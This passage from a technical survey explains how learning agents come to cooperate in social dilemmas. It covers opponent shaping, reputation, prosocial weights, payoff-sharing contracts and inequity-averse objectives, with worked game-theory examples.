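Changes in the environment can also deter defection. Geng and colleagues analysed a donation game with a productive state, where a donation is worth b₁, and a degraded state, where it is worth only b₂. Any defection leads to the degraded state, and mutual cooperation restores the productive one. The agents see the current state but not their partner's action. A defector saves the cost c now but loses b₁ − b₂ in the next round, so cooperation is stable when γ > c / (b₁ − b₂). With a cost of 1 and benefits of 4 and 2, the threshold is again 0.5. Patience supports cooperation here because defection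 reduces the defector's later payoffs, whereas in Gathering it increases them.

The 2017 agents were small networks that learned independently, so their failures do not show what every selfish learner would do. Some later researchers added other agents' payoffs or a penalty for inequality to the objective in these environments. Others kept the selfish objective and changed how the agents learned or whom they trained with.

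### Agents that account for their partner's learning

An ordinary learner asks which change to its strategy would raise its payoff if its partner stayed the same. But the partner is learning too, and what it learns depends on how the agent treats it. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, built this into a method called LOLA. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' strategies and V₁ is the first agent's expected payoff, an ordinary or "naive" learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent instead adjusts θ₁ to increase

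V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the change its partner is about to make in pursuit of its own payoff. The objective is still selfish. However, the agent now takes into account that rewarding cooperation today will make its partner more cooperative after the next update.

Foerster and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays −1 and mutual defection −2. LOLA pairs learned tit-for-tat in 81% of 50 runs, compared with 20.8% for naive pairs. The average payoffs per round also show why an agent might prefer LOLA:

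| Agent's method | Payoff against a naive learner | Payoff against a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |

An agent using LOLA earns more than one using naive learning, whether its partner is a naive learner or another LOLA agent. Tit-for-tat is not stable for Q-learners, but LOLA agents reach it with the same kind of objective, so the difference comes from the learning rule.

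The method also worked in the Coin Game, where two agents, one red and one blue, pick up red and blue coins on a grid. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it takes, but the other agent loses 2 points if the coin is its colour. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour, whereas about 80% of the coins LOLA agents collected were their own colour. These LOLA agents could read their partner's internal parameters, which a competitor would normally keep secret. When they had to estimate the parameters from the partner's behaviour, the share fell to about 60%.

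LOLA also assumes that the partner is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) points out that this is wrong when both agents use LOLA, since each then expects to influence the other without being influenced in return.

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, simplified the approach. The "advantage" of an action is how much better it is than the agent's average in the same situation. Their method adds a term to the agent's own advantage:

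β × γ × (discounted sum of the agent's past advantages) × (partner's current advantage)

The constant β sets the strength of the term. If β × γ is 0.1 and the agent's past advantages add up to 5, an action that gives its partner an advantage of 2 gets a bonus of 1. If the past advantages add up to −5, the same action gets a penalty of 1. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the agent learns to favour actions that help its partner when things have gone well for the agent, and actions that hurt its partner when they have gone badly. Duque and colleagues derive the formula from the agent's own interest in influencing what its partner learns, although it resembles an objective that counts the partner's payoff.

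*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) reports that this method can handle more than two agents that each see only part of their environment. Duque and colleagues report state-of-the-art cooperation and robustness against exploitation. But later researchers could not reproduce the published results using the method's original settings, and left it out of their comparison.

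Some results in this field do not come from selfish objectives. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), a language model that could influence its partner's learning brought about mutual cooperation in every run of a prisoner's dilemma. But the experimenters had changed that model's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome, and it no longer gained by defecting against a cooperative partner.

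### Cooperation from varied training partners

Agents may not need a special learning rule to learn to cooperate if they train with enough different partners. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used ordinary reinforcement learning to train agents on their own payoffs, giving each a neural network with memory of the whole game. Each agent played half of its 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against another learner and half against fixed strategies drawn at random. The learners came to cooperate with each other, but they ended up defecting when the researchers removed the fixed strategies or told each agent what kind of partner it faced.

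Weis and colleagues explain this in stages, which they tested separately. An agent that meets many unknown partners learns to work out each partner's strategy and adapt to it during the game. This makes it exploitable. A second agent, trained only against a frozen copy of the first, learned to extort it by making cooperation the copy's best response while keeping the larger share for itself. With one of the two training algorithms, the extorting agent earned about 1.25 points per round, more than the 1 point it would get from mutual cooperation.

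When two extorting agents met, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and continued training made both more cooperative. But some of these pairs later fell back into mutual defection under the same algorithm. In this account, cooperation arises when two agents try to exploit each other and are about equally good at it.

Results are less encouraging when the agents are unequal. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to act as a learning rule instead of designing one by hand. After each match of 20 rounds, the network uses the agent's own record of the match to adjust the agent's strategy. It has no access to the partner's strategy or payoffs. The prisoner's dilemma payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0.

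Two agents with this rule both cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over 50 matches, and in 99.8% by the end. An agent with the same trained rule exploited a naive learner, which by the end cooperated in 92.9% of rounds while the agent cooperated in only 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues replayed the games with the agent's final strategy fixed from the first match, the naive learner cooperated in just 14.1% of rounds, which showed that the agent had been drawing out cooperation by changing its strategy over time.

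The cooperation between copies is weaker evidence about selfish objectives than it looks, because when the rule played itself during training, Lee and colleagues credited both agents with the average of their two payoffs. This directly rewarded the rule for helping its copy. The rule learned to exploit naive learners when trained on the agent's own payoff alone. In the Coin Game, the trained rule behaved like an ordinary learner and did not influence its partner's learning, so the method has yet to work beyond simple matrix games.

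### Reputation among strangers

Agents that rarely meet the same partner twice cannot rely on retaliation, but they can respond to how a partner treated others. Geng and colleagues give the condition under which a simple reputation system sustains cooperation in the donation game. Agents earn a good reputation by donating and a bad one by refusing, and they donate only to partners they believe to be good. If an agent can see its partner's reputation with probability q, cooperation is stable when γ × q > c/b, where γ is the discount factor, c is the cost of donating and b is the benefit to the recipient. A donor loses c now but gains b in the next round if its next partner would otherwise have seen a bad reputation. With a cost of 1, a benefit of 4 and a reputation that is visible half the time, the discount factor must exceed 0.5.

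Under this system, an agent that refuses to help a partner with a bad reputation gets a bad reputation itself. A norm called stern judging corrects this flaw by also treating it as good to refuse such a partner and bad to help one.

Stability does not mean that agents will learn to use reputations. A label such as "good" has no effect until enough agents treat its holders differently, and selfish learners struggle to coordinate on this. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) addressed the problem by adding some agents with a fixed strategy and giving the learners an extra reward based on a simulated encounter with themselves. When the benefit was five times the cost, having 5% fixed agents in the population was enough for at least 90% cooperation. The extra reward alone did not solve the coordination problem, and it meant that the learners were no longer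 maximising only their own payoff.

*Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) measured cooperation and fairness among 50 Q-learners, 45 in a majority group and 5 in a minority. A donation cost the donor 1 and was worth 10 to the recipient. Each agent could see whether its partner belonged to its own group and whether the partner's reputation was good or bad. Fairness was the average payoff of the worse-off group divided by that of the better-off group.

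High cooperation can hide severe unfairness in such a population. If majority members donated only to each other and minority members neither gave nor received anything, about 81% of random encounters would still end in a donation, but fairness would be zero.

Stern judging led to high levels of both cooperation and fairness. The results were less reliable when stern judging applied only within groups and the simpler norm applied between them. Some populations still learned to cooperate fairly, but often only the majority benefited. The agents' objective was the same under every norm, so the difference came from how the system assigned reputations.

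The learning rule also made cooperation easier to discover. When an agent received a donation, it credited the benefit to its own last action in the same kind of encounter, even if that action had involved a different partner. Ordinary Q-learners would have to learn the link between giving and later receiving through their estimates of future payoffs. Smit and Santos also fixed the norm in each simulation, so the agents learned how to act under it but did not decide who counted as good.

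## Objectives that count other agents' payoffs

Instead of relying on retaliation or reputation to make cooperation profitable, a developer can write the other agents' payoffs into the objective. The simplest version adds them up and multiplies the sum by a constant:

objective = own payoff + w × (sum of the other agents' payoffs)

The constant w is the prosocial weight. At w = 0 the agent is selfish. At w = 1 it counts everyone equally, so its objective is the group's total payoff. A negative w makes the agent spiteful, which means it will give up some of its own payoff to reduce someone else's.

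### How much weight is enough

In the public goods game with four players and m = 0.4, a player who contributes one token gets 0.4 back, a net loss of 0.6. The other three gain 0.4 each, or 1.2 in total. Contributing the token therefore changes the player's objective by −0.6 + 1.2w, which is positive when w is above 0.5. This change doesn't depend on what the others contribute, so an agent with a weight above 0.5 always contributes everything, and an agent with a lower weight contributes nothing.

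In general, the contributor loses 1 − m and the others gain (N − 1)m, so the threshold is

w = (1 − m) / ((N − 1)m)

The game is a social dilemma when m is between 1/N and 1. As m rises across this range, the threshold weight falls from 1 to 0. An agent that maximises the group total will therefore contribute in any such game, and so will an agent with a smaller weight that is still above the threshold.

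The effect of group size depends on what stays fixed as the group grows. If each contributed token still returns 0.4 to every player, as with a street light that serves any number of passers-by, the threshold falls because each contribution benefits more players. If the pool still multiplies contributions by 1.6 and divides the result among more people, the threshold rises slightly, towards 1/1.6, or 0.625.

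| Players | Threshold for w if m stays at 0.4 | Threshold for w if the multiplier stays at 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.62 |

In other games, the threshold depends on what the partner does. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating with a cooperator is better when 3 + 3w > 5, so the weight w must exceed 2/3. Cooperating with a defector is better when 5w > 1 + w, so w must exceed only 1/4. An agent with a weight of 0.5 would therefore do best by cooperating with defectors and defecting against cooperators, a pattern its developer is unlikely to have wanted.

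A "collective" term in an objective can count only the agent's own payoff. *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities*, by Orzan, Acar and colleagues, splits a player's payoff into the tokens it keeps and its share of the pool, and calls that share the collective reward. The paper's agents raise this share to a power that represents their attitude to risk, and risk-averse agents contributed much less.

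### Social value orientation

Social value orientation is a measure psychologists use to describe how people weigh their own outcomes against other people's. It is an angle on a graph with the agent's own payoff on the horizontal axis and the others' average payoff on the vertical axis. An agent at 0° values only its own payoff, one at 90° values only the others' payoffs, and one at 45° weighs the two equally. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) gives the usual categories: competitive below about −12°, individualistic up to 22°, prosocial up to 57° and altruistic beyond that.

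For an agent with a linear objective, w is the tangent of the angle, divided by N − 1. An angle of 45° gives w = 1 with two players but only 1/3 with four, because the angle is based on the average of the other players' payoffs rather than their sum. An agent in the middle of the prosocial range would therefore contribute nothing in the four-player example.

In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), McKee, Gemp and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents with different orientations. Groups of five agents played one of two grid games. In Cleanup, agents earn a point for each apple they pick, but apples grow only while a nearby river is clean enough. Cleaning the river earns nothing and requires leaving the orchard. In HarvestPatch, apples regrow in patches, and a patch dies permanently when an agent takes its last apple. In both games,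 agents could also give up a few points to fine each other, so totals could be negative.

| Orientations in the population | Group total in HarvestPatch | Group total in Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | −10 |
| All 45° | 666 | 1 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 564 |
| Mixed, averaging 45° | 764 | 6 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

Each of these agents received its own reward minus a penalty for any gap between its target angle and the angle of the actual payoffs. This differs from the linear objective. A group whose members all earn equally little meets a 45° target perfectly, which may explain why that orientation barely helped.

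McKee and colleagues argue that agents from mixed populations learn more general skills because they meet partners who behave in different ways. The group totals are weak evidence that diversity itself raised payoffs. The best Cleanup result came from mixed populations averaging 75°, but uniform populations were tested only at 0°, 45° and 90°, so the angle may matter as much as the mixture. At 45°, where both kinds of population were tested, the mixture made little difference.

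### Prosocial agents in stag hunts

A prosocial weight can help an agent's own payoff when cooperation fails because of mistrust. Take the earlier stag hunt, with payoffs of 4 for a shared stag, 3 for a hare and 0 for hunting the stag alone. If the agent believes that its partner will hunt the stag with probability p, a selfish agent joins in when 4p > 3, so p must exceed 0.75. With a prosocial weight, the condition becomes

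p > 0.75 / (1 + w)

At w = 1, the agent hunts the stag if it is at least 37.5% confident that its partner will turn up. If w is below −0.25, the required probability is above 1, so an agent this spiteful refuses to hunt the stag even if its partner is certain to turn up.

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) proved in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* that raising the weight either player puts on the other's payoff leads the players to hunt together from a wider range of starting beliefs. One prosocial agent can be enough, because its partner sees it hunting, becomes more confident that it will hunt again, and starts to hunt too. In their two-player simulations, making one agent fully prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial.

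The result was less reliable in larger groups. With five agents on a star-shaped network, a prosocial agent at the centre greatly increased the chance that everyone would hunt. When all five were connected to each other, a single prosocial agent had little influence. Peysakhovich and Lerer also tested a game in which each player's effort reduces its own payoff, but the lowest effort in the group determines everyone's benefit. The agents still coordinated poorly in this game when all five were prosocial.

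Two grid games show that the effect of one prosocial agent also depends on how often early random play leads to cooperation. In the first, an agent can pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matures, when picking it gives both agents 2 points. Random early play often produced mature plants, so a partner could easily learn to wait, and one prosocial agent helped. In the second, a stag chased the nearest agent, and the two agents rarely reached it together by chance. One prosocial agent made little difference because it learned to avoid the stag before it had experienced a joint catch.

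### Sharing payoffs by contract

Agents can also come to care about each other's payoffs by agreeing to share them. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, study contracts in which each player keeps a share s of its payoff and divides the rest equally among the others. The players' objectives stay selfish, but each now receives part of what the others earn. The effect on their choices is the same as that of a prosocial weight of

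w = (1 − s) / ((N − 1)s)

Willis and colleagues look for the largest share of its payoff that each player can keep while cooperation is still its best choice whatever the others do. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, that share is 3/4, or w = 1/3. In the four-player pool, it is 40%, with 20% going to each of the other players.

The share of their payoffs that players can keep falls as groups grow. If cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the others' payoffs by 3 in total, divided equally, players can keep 3/4 of their payoffs in a pair, 3/5 in a group of three and only 1/4 in a group of ten. The equivalent prosocial weight, which a player puts on each other player's payoff, is 1/3 in every case, but a player in a larger group gives away more in total because it has to give a stake to more players.

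Better-targeted transfers can avoid this. If each player's cooperation benefits only its neighbour in a ring, the neighbour can give that player 1/4 of its payoff and everyone keeps 3/4, however large the ring is. When everyone affects everyone else equally, targeting cannot reduce the transfers needed.

Sharing payoffs doesn't solve every coordination problem. Willis and colleagues describe a three-player game in which the total payoff is highest when exactly two players cooperate. Equal sharing gives all three the same incentives, so it cannot determine which of them should defect. The players have to agree in advance who will defect and then use unequal transfers.

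### Thresholds for trained agents

The thresholds above come from solving small games exactly, which is impossible for games with many steps. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated thresholds for these longer games by training agents. They trained selfish agents, adding one player at a time until there were seven. They then made the agents share more and more of their rewards, and looked for the point where the group's total reward stopped improving.

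In a harvesting game with apple patches, the average total was 295 when agents kept 33% of their rewards and 540 when they kept 29%. In a version of Cleanup, the estimated threshold for the share kept was between 25% and 29%. These figures correspond to prosocial weights of about 0.33 to 0.4 in the harvesting game and 0.4 to 0.5 in Cleanup. Each estimate is based on five training runs.

The estimates are conservative because the agents had started from selfish habits. When Willis and colleagues started with agents that had only played alone, the agents also learned to cooperate with somewhat less sharing, though more slowly. Even the cooperative groups did not find the best outcome in the harvesting game, where one agent playing alone collected more apples than all seven together.

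Sharing payoffs did not help in a third game, in which five agents eat mushrooms that benefit either the eater or the group. One type benefits everyone equally, and eating it was the best choice even for a selfish agent, because more of that type then grows and the other agents eat it too. Agents often missed this because the benefit came many steps later. Their failure to cooperate was a learning problem, so changing whose payoffs they counted did not fix it.

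### Evolved social motives

A developer may not know which weight suits a given game. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) used an evolutionary process to shape the objective instead. Each agent's objective was its own reward plus the output of a tiny neural network, the "reward network", whose inputs were every player's recent rewards. Agents learned to play by reinforcement learning, while selection and random mutation gradually changed the reward networks. Five agents at a time, from a population of 50, played Cleanup or a harvesting game.

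The result depended on what evolution selected for. When each agent had its own reward network and evolution favoured agents with high individual payoffs, the networks mostly evolved to reward selfish behaviour. With random partners, these agents did no better in Cleanup than agents without a reward network, whose total group payoff was about zero.

Wang and colleagues then gave all five players in a game the same reward network. They selected reward networks by the group's total payoff and the other parts of each agent by its individual payoff. These groups cooperated about as well as agents with a hand-written penalty for inequality. Individual reward networks also led to cooperation if the experimenters matched cooperative agents with each other, so that these agents benefited from cooperating.

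With evolution, the experimenters therefore no longer had to choose w by hand, but they still had to build in the group's interest through selection or matching. The evolved motives also differed between games. In Cleanup, agents only had to find other agents' rewards rewarding, whereas the harvesting game seemed to need a more complex rule, perhaps to discourage others from taking too many apples.

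### Learning from a shared reward

Developers could set w to 1 so that each agent maximises the group total, which always gives it a reason to cooperate in a social dilemma. But the agent then has to work out how much of the total its own action caused, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem.

In a public goods game, an agent rewarded for the group's total payoff has more trouble detecting the effect of its own choice as the group grows. Suppose each player contributes either all 10 tokens or nothing, with equal probability, and the pool multiplies contributions by 1.6. One player's contribution raises the group total by 6 tokens. The other players' random choices make the total vary by about 5 tokens (one standard deviation) if there are three of them and about 30 if there are 99, so the agent's own effect is hard to detect in the larger group. A selfish agent in that group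 can detect its own effect much more easily, because contributing lowers its payoff by 9.84 tokens, while the others' choices make its payoff vary by less than 1.

An agent trained only on the joint payoff may learn to do very little, because it receives that payoff whether or not it helps. Wei, Ogura and colleagues cite this "lazy agent" problem as a reason not to train agents on the joint payoff alone (*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, 2022). Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn that prosocial rewards are noisier and can slow learning when an agent has little influence on others.

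This gives developers a reason to use the smallest weight that makes cooperation worthwhile. In 2025 experiments by Willis and colleagues, agents that began training with single-player habits did best at the estimated threshold weight, outperforming those trained on the group total. Willis and colleagues suggest that keeping more of its own reward helps an agent learn the results of its actions.

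### Whose payoffs, and in what units

Adding payoffs together assumes that a unit is worth the same to everyone. Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. If one player's payoffs are multiplied by three, that player gives up 3 by cooperating and still adds 3 to its partner's payoff, so its threshold rises from 1/3 to 1. Its partner now gives up 1 to add 9, so the partner's threshold falls to 1/9. Converting one player's payoffs from euros to a less valuable currency would have the same effect. Willis and colleagues therefore require a common currency that all players value equally.

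The agent also needs to know what others receive. Wang and colleagues gave their agents perfect knowledge of every player's rewards, but competitors would rarely reveal theirs. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) tries to get agents to cooperate without that information.

Even when payoffs are comparable and visible, a linear objective does not account for how the group divides its total. An agent that weights the other player's payoff equally with its own (w = 1) is indifferent between 5 tokens each and 10 for one player and none for the other. McKee and colleagues found that their uniformly altruistic populations earned high totals, but a small proportion of agents received most of the rewards. Wei and colleagues addressed both the total and its distribution by combining a weight on others' payoffs with a preference for equality.

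An agent's payoff can also differ greatly depending on whether agents share rewards by contract or only count each other's payoffs in their objectives. In one of the Cleanup groups that Willis and colleagues trained, an agent cleaned full-time and picked no apples. Under a real contract, it would receive part of what the others picked. If its developer had only written their payoffs into its objective, it would have the same incentive to clean but would receive nothing.

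### Matching a partner's cooperativeness

An agent with a fixed prosocial weight can be exploited. In the four-player example, an agent with w = 0.6 contributes all 10 tokens even if the other three contribute nothing. It ends up with 4 tokens, while the others get 14 each. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) reports a similar pattern among language models. Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning a river for a mixed group after two other models had almost stopped, and it received a lower payoff as a result.

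Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that an agent weight its partner's payoff by how cooperative the partner is. If V₁ and V₂ are the two agents' expected payoffs, the first agent maximises V₁ + αV₂ and the second maximises V₂ + βV₁. Each weight lies between 0 and 1 and measures how cooperative that agent is. The first agent estimates β and sets α to that estimate, perhaps adding a little to give its partner the benefit of the doubt.

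The agent can estimate its partner's β from the partner's actions. It starts with a probability for each possible β and raises the probability of values that make the observed action likely. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a partner cooperates if β is above 1/3 and defects if it is below. If all values are equally likely at first, the average β after a defection is 1/6, so the agent defects in return. After cooperation the average is 2/3, so the agent cooperates. An agent that uses only the last move would therefore play tit-for-tat.

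The method is more useful in games that allow partial cooperation, because an agent can then infer its partner's weight from many different actions. Baumann argues that agents could often cooperate partially where they can't cooperate fully, and that an agent with even a small weight will help when doing so reduces its own payoff only slightly. Alternatively, the agent can infer β from its own payoffs, since a more cooperative partner should raise them.

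Baumann reports no experiments for this method, and assumes without proof that raising an agent's own weight lowers its payoff. The stag hunt is a counterexample, because a prosocial agent can earn more by drawing its partner into the hunt. Estimating β is also difficult if the agent or its partner misunderstands the game, because a well-meant action can then look like defection.

Agents may also disagree about what counts as full cooperation. Baumann notes that one side may consider an outcome fair while the other sees it as exploitation, even if both know all the payoffs. If each then infers from the other's behaviour that it gives little weight to the other side's payoffs, and lowers its own weight to match, two agents that both want to cooperate could end up defecting.

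## Objectives that reward equality

A team can maximise its total payoff and still divide it very unequally. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, Grupen, Selman and Lee (2022) trained three pursuers to catch an evader. A capture earned 50 points, each step without a capture brought a small penalty, and each pursuer was trained to maximise the team's total. These teams kept catching the evader even when it moved twice as fast as they did. Pursuers rewarded only for their own captures did much worse once they were no longer faster than the evader.

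In the successful teams, one pursuer made most of the captures while the other two herded the evader towards it. All three had the same abilities, and the roles emerged during training. Herding didn't put a pursuer at a disadvantage under its own objective, since each received the team's total reward. But if only the agent that made a capture had been rewarded for it, the two herders would have received little.

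Grupen and colleagues studied three pursuers chasing an evader, and measured fairness by the mutual information between an agent's identity and its reward. This is zero if every pursuer is equally likely to make the capture. They equalised the pursuers' chances by giving all three the same policy, so that swapping two pursuers' positions also swapped their actions. However, identical policies prevent agents from specialising, and the capture rate fell steeply once the pursuers were slower than about 0.9 times the evader's speed. A softer version instead penalised each pursuer for moving differently from its teammates. This hardly reduced captures at speeds down to 0.8, but reduced them more and more as even slower speeds made the task harder.

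Both versions reward similar behaviour and leave payoffs to follow from it. Most other work writes the payoffs themselves into the objective.

### Envy and guilt

The best-known formula for this comes from economics. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed it in 1999 to explain how people play experimental games. For player i in a group of n, with payoffs x, the objective is

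xᵢ − a / (n − 1) × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − b / (n − 1) × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

where each sum runs over the other players. The first sum adds up how far others are ahead of the player, and the second how far they are behind. The weights a and b are often called envy and guilt. Inequality between two other players does not enter the formula at all.

A player with a guilt weight of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a token and giving it to one partner who has less. At a guilt weight of 1, the player would be willing to throw a token away to reduce its lead. Fehr and Schmidt consider this implausible for people, so they keep the guilt weight, b, below 1. They also assume the weight on being behind, a, is at least as large as b, because people usually mind being behind more than being ahead.

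Take an ultimatum game over 10 tokens in which the responder has an envy weight of 1. If it accepts an offer of 3, it ends up 4 tokens behind, so its objective is 3 − 4 = −1. Refusing gives both players nothing and an objective of zero, so it refuses. An offer of 4 leaves it only 2 behind and scores 2, so it accepts. In general, it accepts a share s of the sum if s − a(1 − 2s) is at least zero, which means

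s ≥ a / (1 + 2a)

The minimum is one third when a = 1 and four ninths when a = 4. It never exceeds one half, no matter how large a becomes.

Each extra token a proposer offers reduces its payoff by 1 and its lead over the responder by 2, so its objective changes by −1 + 2b, where b is the guilt weight. If b is above 0.5, the proposer offers half. If b is lower, it offers only the least the responder will accept, if it knows what that is.

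Envy among responders can raise even a selfish proposer's offer. To match the results of ultimatum experiments, Fehr and Schmidt assume that 30% of people have an envy weight of 0, 30% of 0.5, 30% of 1 and 10% of 4. If a selfish proposer offers a third of the 10 tokens to this population, responders accept 90% of the time and it earns 6 tokens on average. If it offers a quarter, they accept 60% of the time and it earns 4.5.

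De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008), in *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, gave the same objective to simple learning agents and extended the ultimatum game to more players, who take portions one after another, with the last getting the remainder. They report results compatible with human play. With an envy weight of 0.6, the last player needs at least 27% of the sum to accept in a two-player game, but only 16% with three players.

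The formula fits some human behaviour badly. In the dictator game, it predicts that people give either half or nothing, depending on whether b is above 0.5, yet many give something in between. Fehr and Schmidt suggest fixing this by making the penalty for being ahead grow faster than the lead.

### Conditional contributions

In the four-player public goods game, each contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to every player. Suppose three players contribute all 10 of their tokens. If the fourth does too, everyone gets 16. If it contributes nothing, it gets 22 and is 10 ahead of each of the others, so with a guilt weight of b its objective is 22 − 10b. Contributing is at least as good if 16 ≥ 22 − 10b, which means b ≥ 0.6. If all four players have a guilt weight this high, full contribution is an equilibrium.

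It is also an equilibrium for every agent to contribute nothing. A lone contributor would get 4 while the others got 14, so it would lose tokens and fall behind. An agent with a prosocial weight above 0.5 would contribute regardless of what the others did. An agent with a high guilt weight contributes only if enough others do, which protects it from free-riders but can leave the pool empty.

A single selfish player can cause this collapse. When one player free-rides, each of the three contributors gets 12, and its objective is 12 − 10a/3. A contributor that stops gets 18, level with the free-rider and 10 ahead of the two remaining contributors, so its objective becomes 18 − 20b/3. It keeps contributing only if 2b − a ≥ 1.8. Fehr and Schmidt assume that, for people, b is below 1 and a is at least as large as b, which makes this impossible. A developer could choose other weights for AI agents.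 For example, three agents with a guilt weight of 0.95 and no envy would keep contributing alongside the free-rider.

Envy helps when players can pay to reduce a free-rider's payoff, because it makes them willing to do so. In the four-player game, one player with an envy weight of 1.5 and a guilt weight of 0.6 can sustain full contribution among selfish players if removing a token costs that player less than 0.2 tokens. Fehr and Schmidt cite an experiment with the same group size and return in which about 80% of people contributed everything in the final round when they could punish. Without punishment, most contributed close to nothing.

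Neither weight has any effect when no single player can prevent inequality. Suppose several proposers compete for one responder, who can accept only the highest offer. A losing proposer gets nothing and has less than the responder anyway, so it prefers to outbid its rivals. The responder therefore gets the entire sum, whatever weights the players have.

### Envy and guilt in learned behaviour

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, brought this objective into deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks on rewards. In a game with many steps, agents rarely collect apples at the same moment, so comparing their rewards step by step would make them look unequal almost all the time. Hughes and colleagues compared smoothed rewards instead:

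smoothed reward = γ × λ × previous smoothed reward + current reward

Here γ is the discount factor and λ sets how quickly past rewards fade. If γ × λ is 0.9, an apple counts as 1 when the agent picks it, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later.

Groups of five agents played the river-cleaning game Cleanup and a second game, Harvest, where apples grow back more slowly if few are left nearby and never return to an area that agents have stripped bare. In both games, an agent could spend 1 point to fine another agent 50. Envy and guilt helped in different games:

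| Weight in the objective | Effect in Cleanup | Effect in Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Large improvement, if most agents have it | Small improvement when all five have it |
| Envy | No improvement | Large improvement, even when only one agent has it |

In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead can quickly reduce its guilt penalty by cleaning, which produces apples for the others. In Harvest, it would have to leave apples alone, and the penalty is a poor guide to when to do this because the pattern of apples keeps changing. An envious agent fines others when they take too much, which teaches them to stop in Harvest but doesn't teach them to clean in Cleanup.

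Hughes and colleagues argue that both weights work by giving agents an early warning. Overharvesting brings an immediate reward but does its damage later, so an ordinary learner struggles to connect the damage to the action. A penalty for inequality arrives at about the same time as the selfish action. When they delayed the penalty, its benefit disappeared.

In Harvest, the agents cooperated but lost large amounts to fines. In Cleanup, agents with guilt were easy to exploit, so most of the group had to have guilt. The best weights in the search were 5 for envy and 0.05 for guilt. This guilt weight can't be compared directly with the 0.6 needed in the public goods game, because smoothing counts each apple again in many later steps.

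### Maximising the product of payoffs

An objective can also favour equality without measuring the gaps between payoffs. Suppose two agents can receive either 10 and 2 tokens, or 5 each. The first option has the larger total, 12 against 10, but the second has the larger product, 25 against 20. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of the payoffs. Engineers call this standard proportional fairness and first used it to share capacity in telecommunications networks. A logarithm rises by the same amount with every doubling, so raising a payoff from 2 to 4 counts as much as raising one from 5 to 10.

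Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, combined this standard with a prosocial weight:

objective = log(own payoff) + w × (sum of the logs of the other agents' payoffs)

In a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium under this objective if

w ≥ (log T − log R) / (log R − log S)

where T is the payoff for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation and S for cooperating alone. All payoffs must be positive. With payoffs of 6, 4, 2 and 1, the threshold is 0.29, compared with 0.67 when the objective adds up the payoffs themselves. It is never above 1 if mutual cooperation has the largest total payoff.

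Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium until w exceeds 0.63. At w = 0.5, an agent therefore cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors. An agent that adds up payoffs with the same weight does the opposite. They differ because logarithms give the most weight to whoever would end up with very little.

The thresholds depend on where the payoff scale starts. If every payoff in this game were 9 points higher, the first threshold would rise from 0.29 to 0.55, even though defecting would still change the payoffs by the same number of points as before. A developer who uses this objective therefore has to decide what counts as a payoff of zero.

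Xu and colleagues trained seven agents in Cleanup with w = 1, so they all had the same objective. Agents that maximised the sum of logarithms collected about 120 apples per game, shared fairly evenly, compared with about 40 for agents that maximised the total. In the second group, only two agents learned to harvest, and the Gini index was near 0.8 (0 is perfect equality, and a value close to 1 means one agent has everything).

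The low total must come from a failure to learn, since any group that maximised its total would have collected at least 120 apples. The logarithmic objective makes credit assignment easier. It divides each agent's reward signal by that agent's expected payoff, so apples that go to agents with high payoffs have less influence on what the others learn.

Among the weights on other agents that Xu and colleagues compared, 0.7 produced the most apples, while the full weight of 1 produced the fewest apples and the least equality. They have no proof that their algorithms converge to an equilibrium, and they tested the algorithms only in Cleanup, with apples plentiful enough that seven agents put little pressure on the supply.

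### Adjusting altruism and equality separately

Wei and colleagues use a formula that contains both the total and the product as special cases. For two agents, the objective is

(k × own payoff^ρ + (1 − k) × other's payoff^ρ)^(1/ρ)

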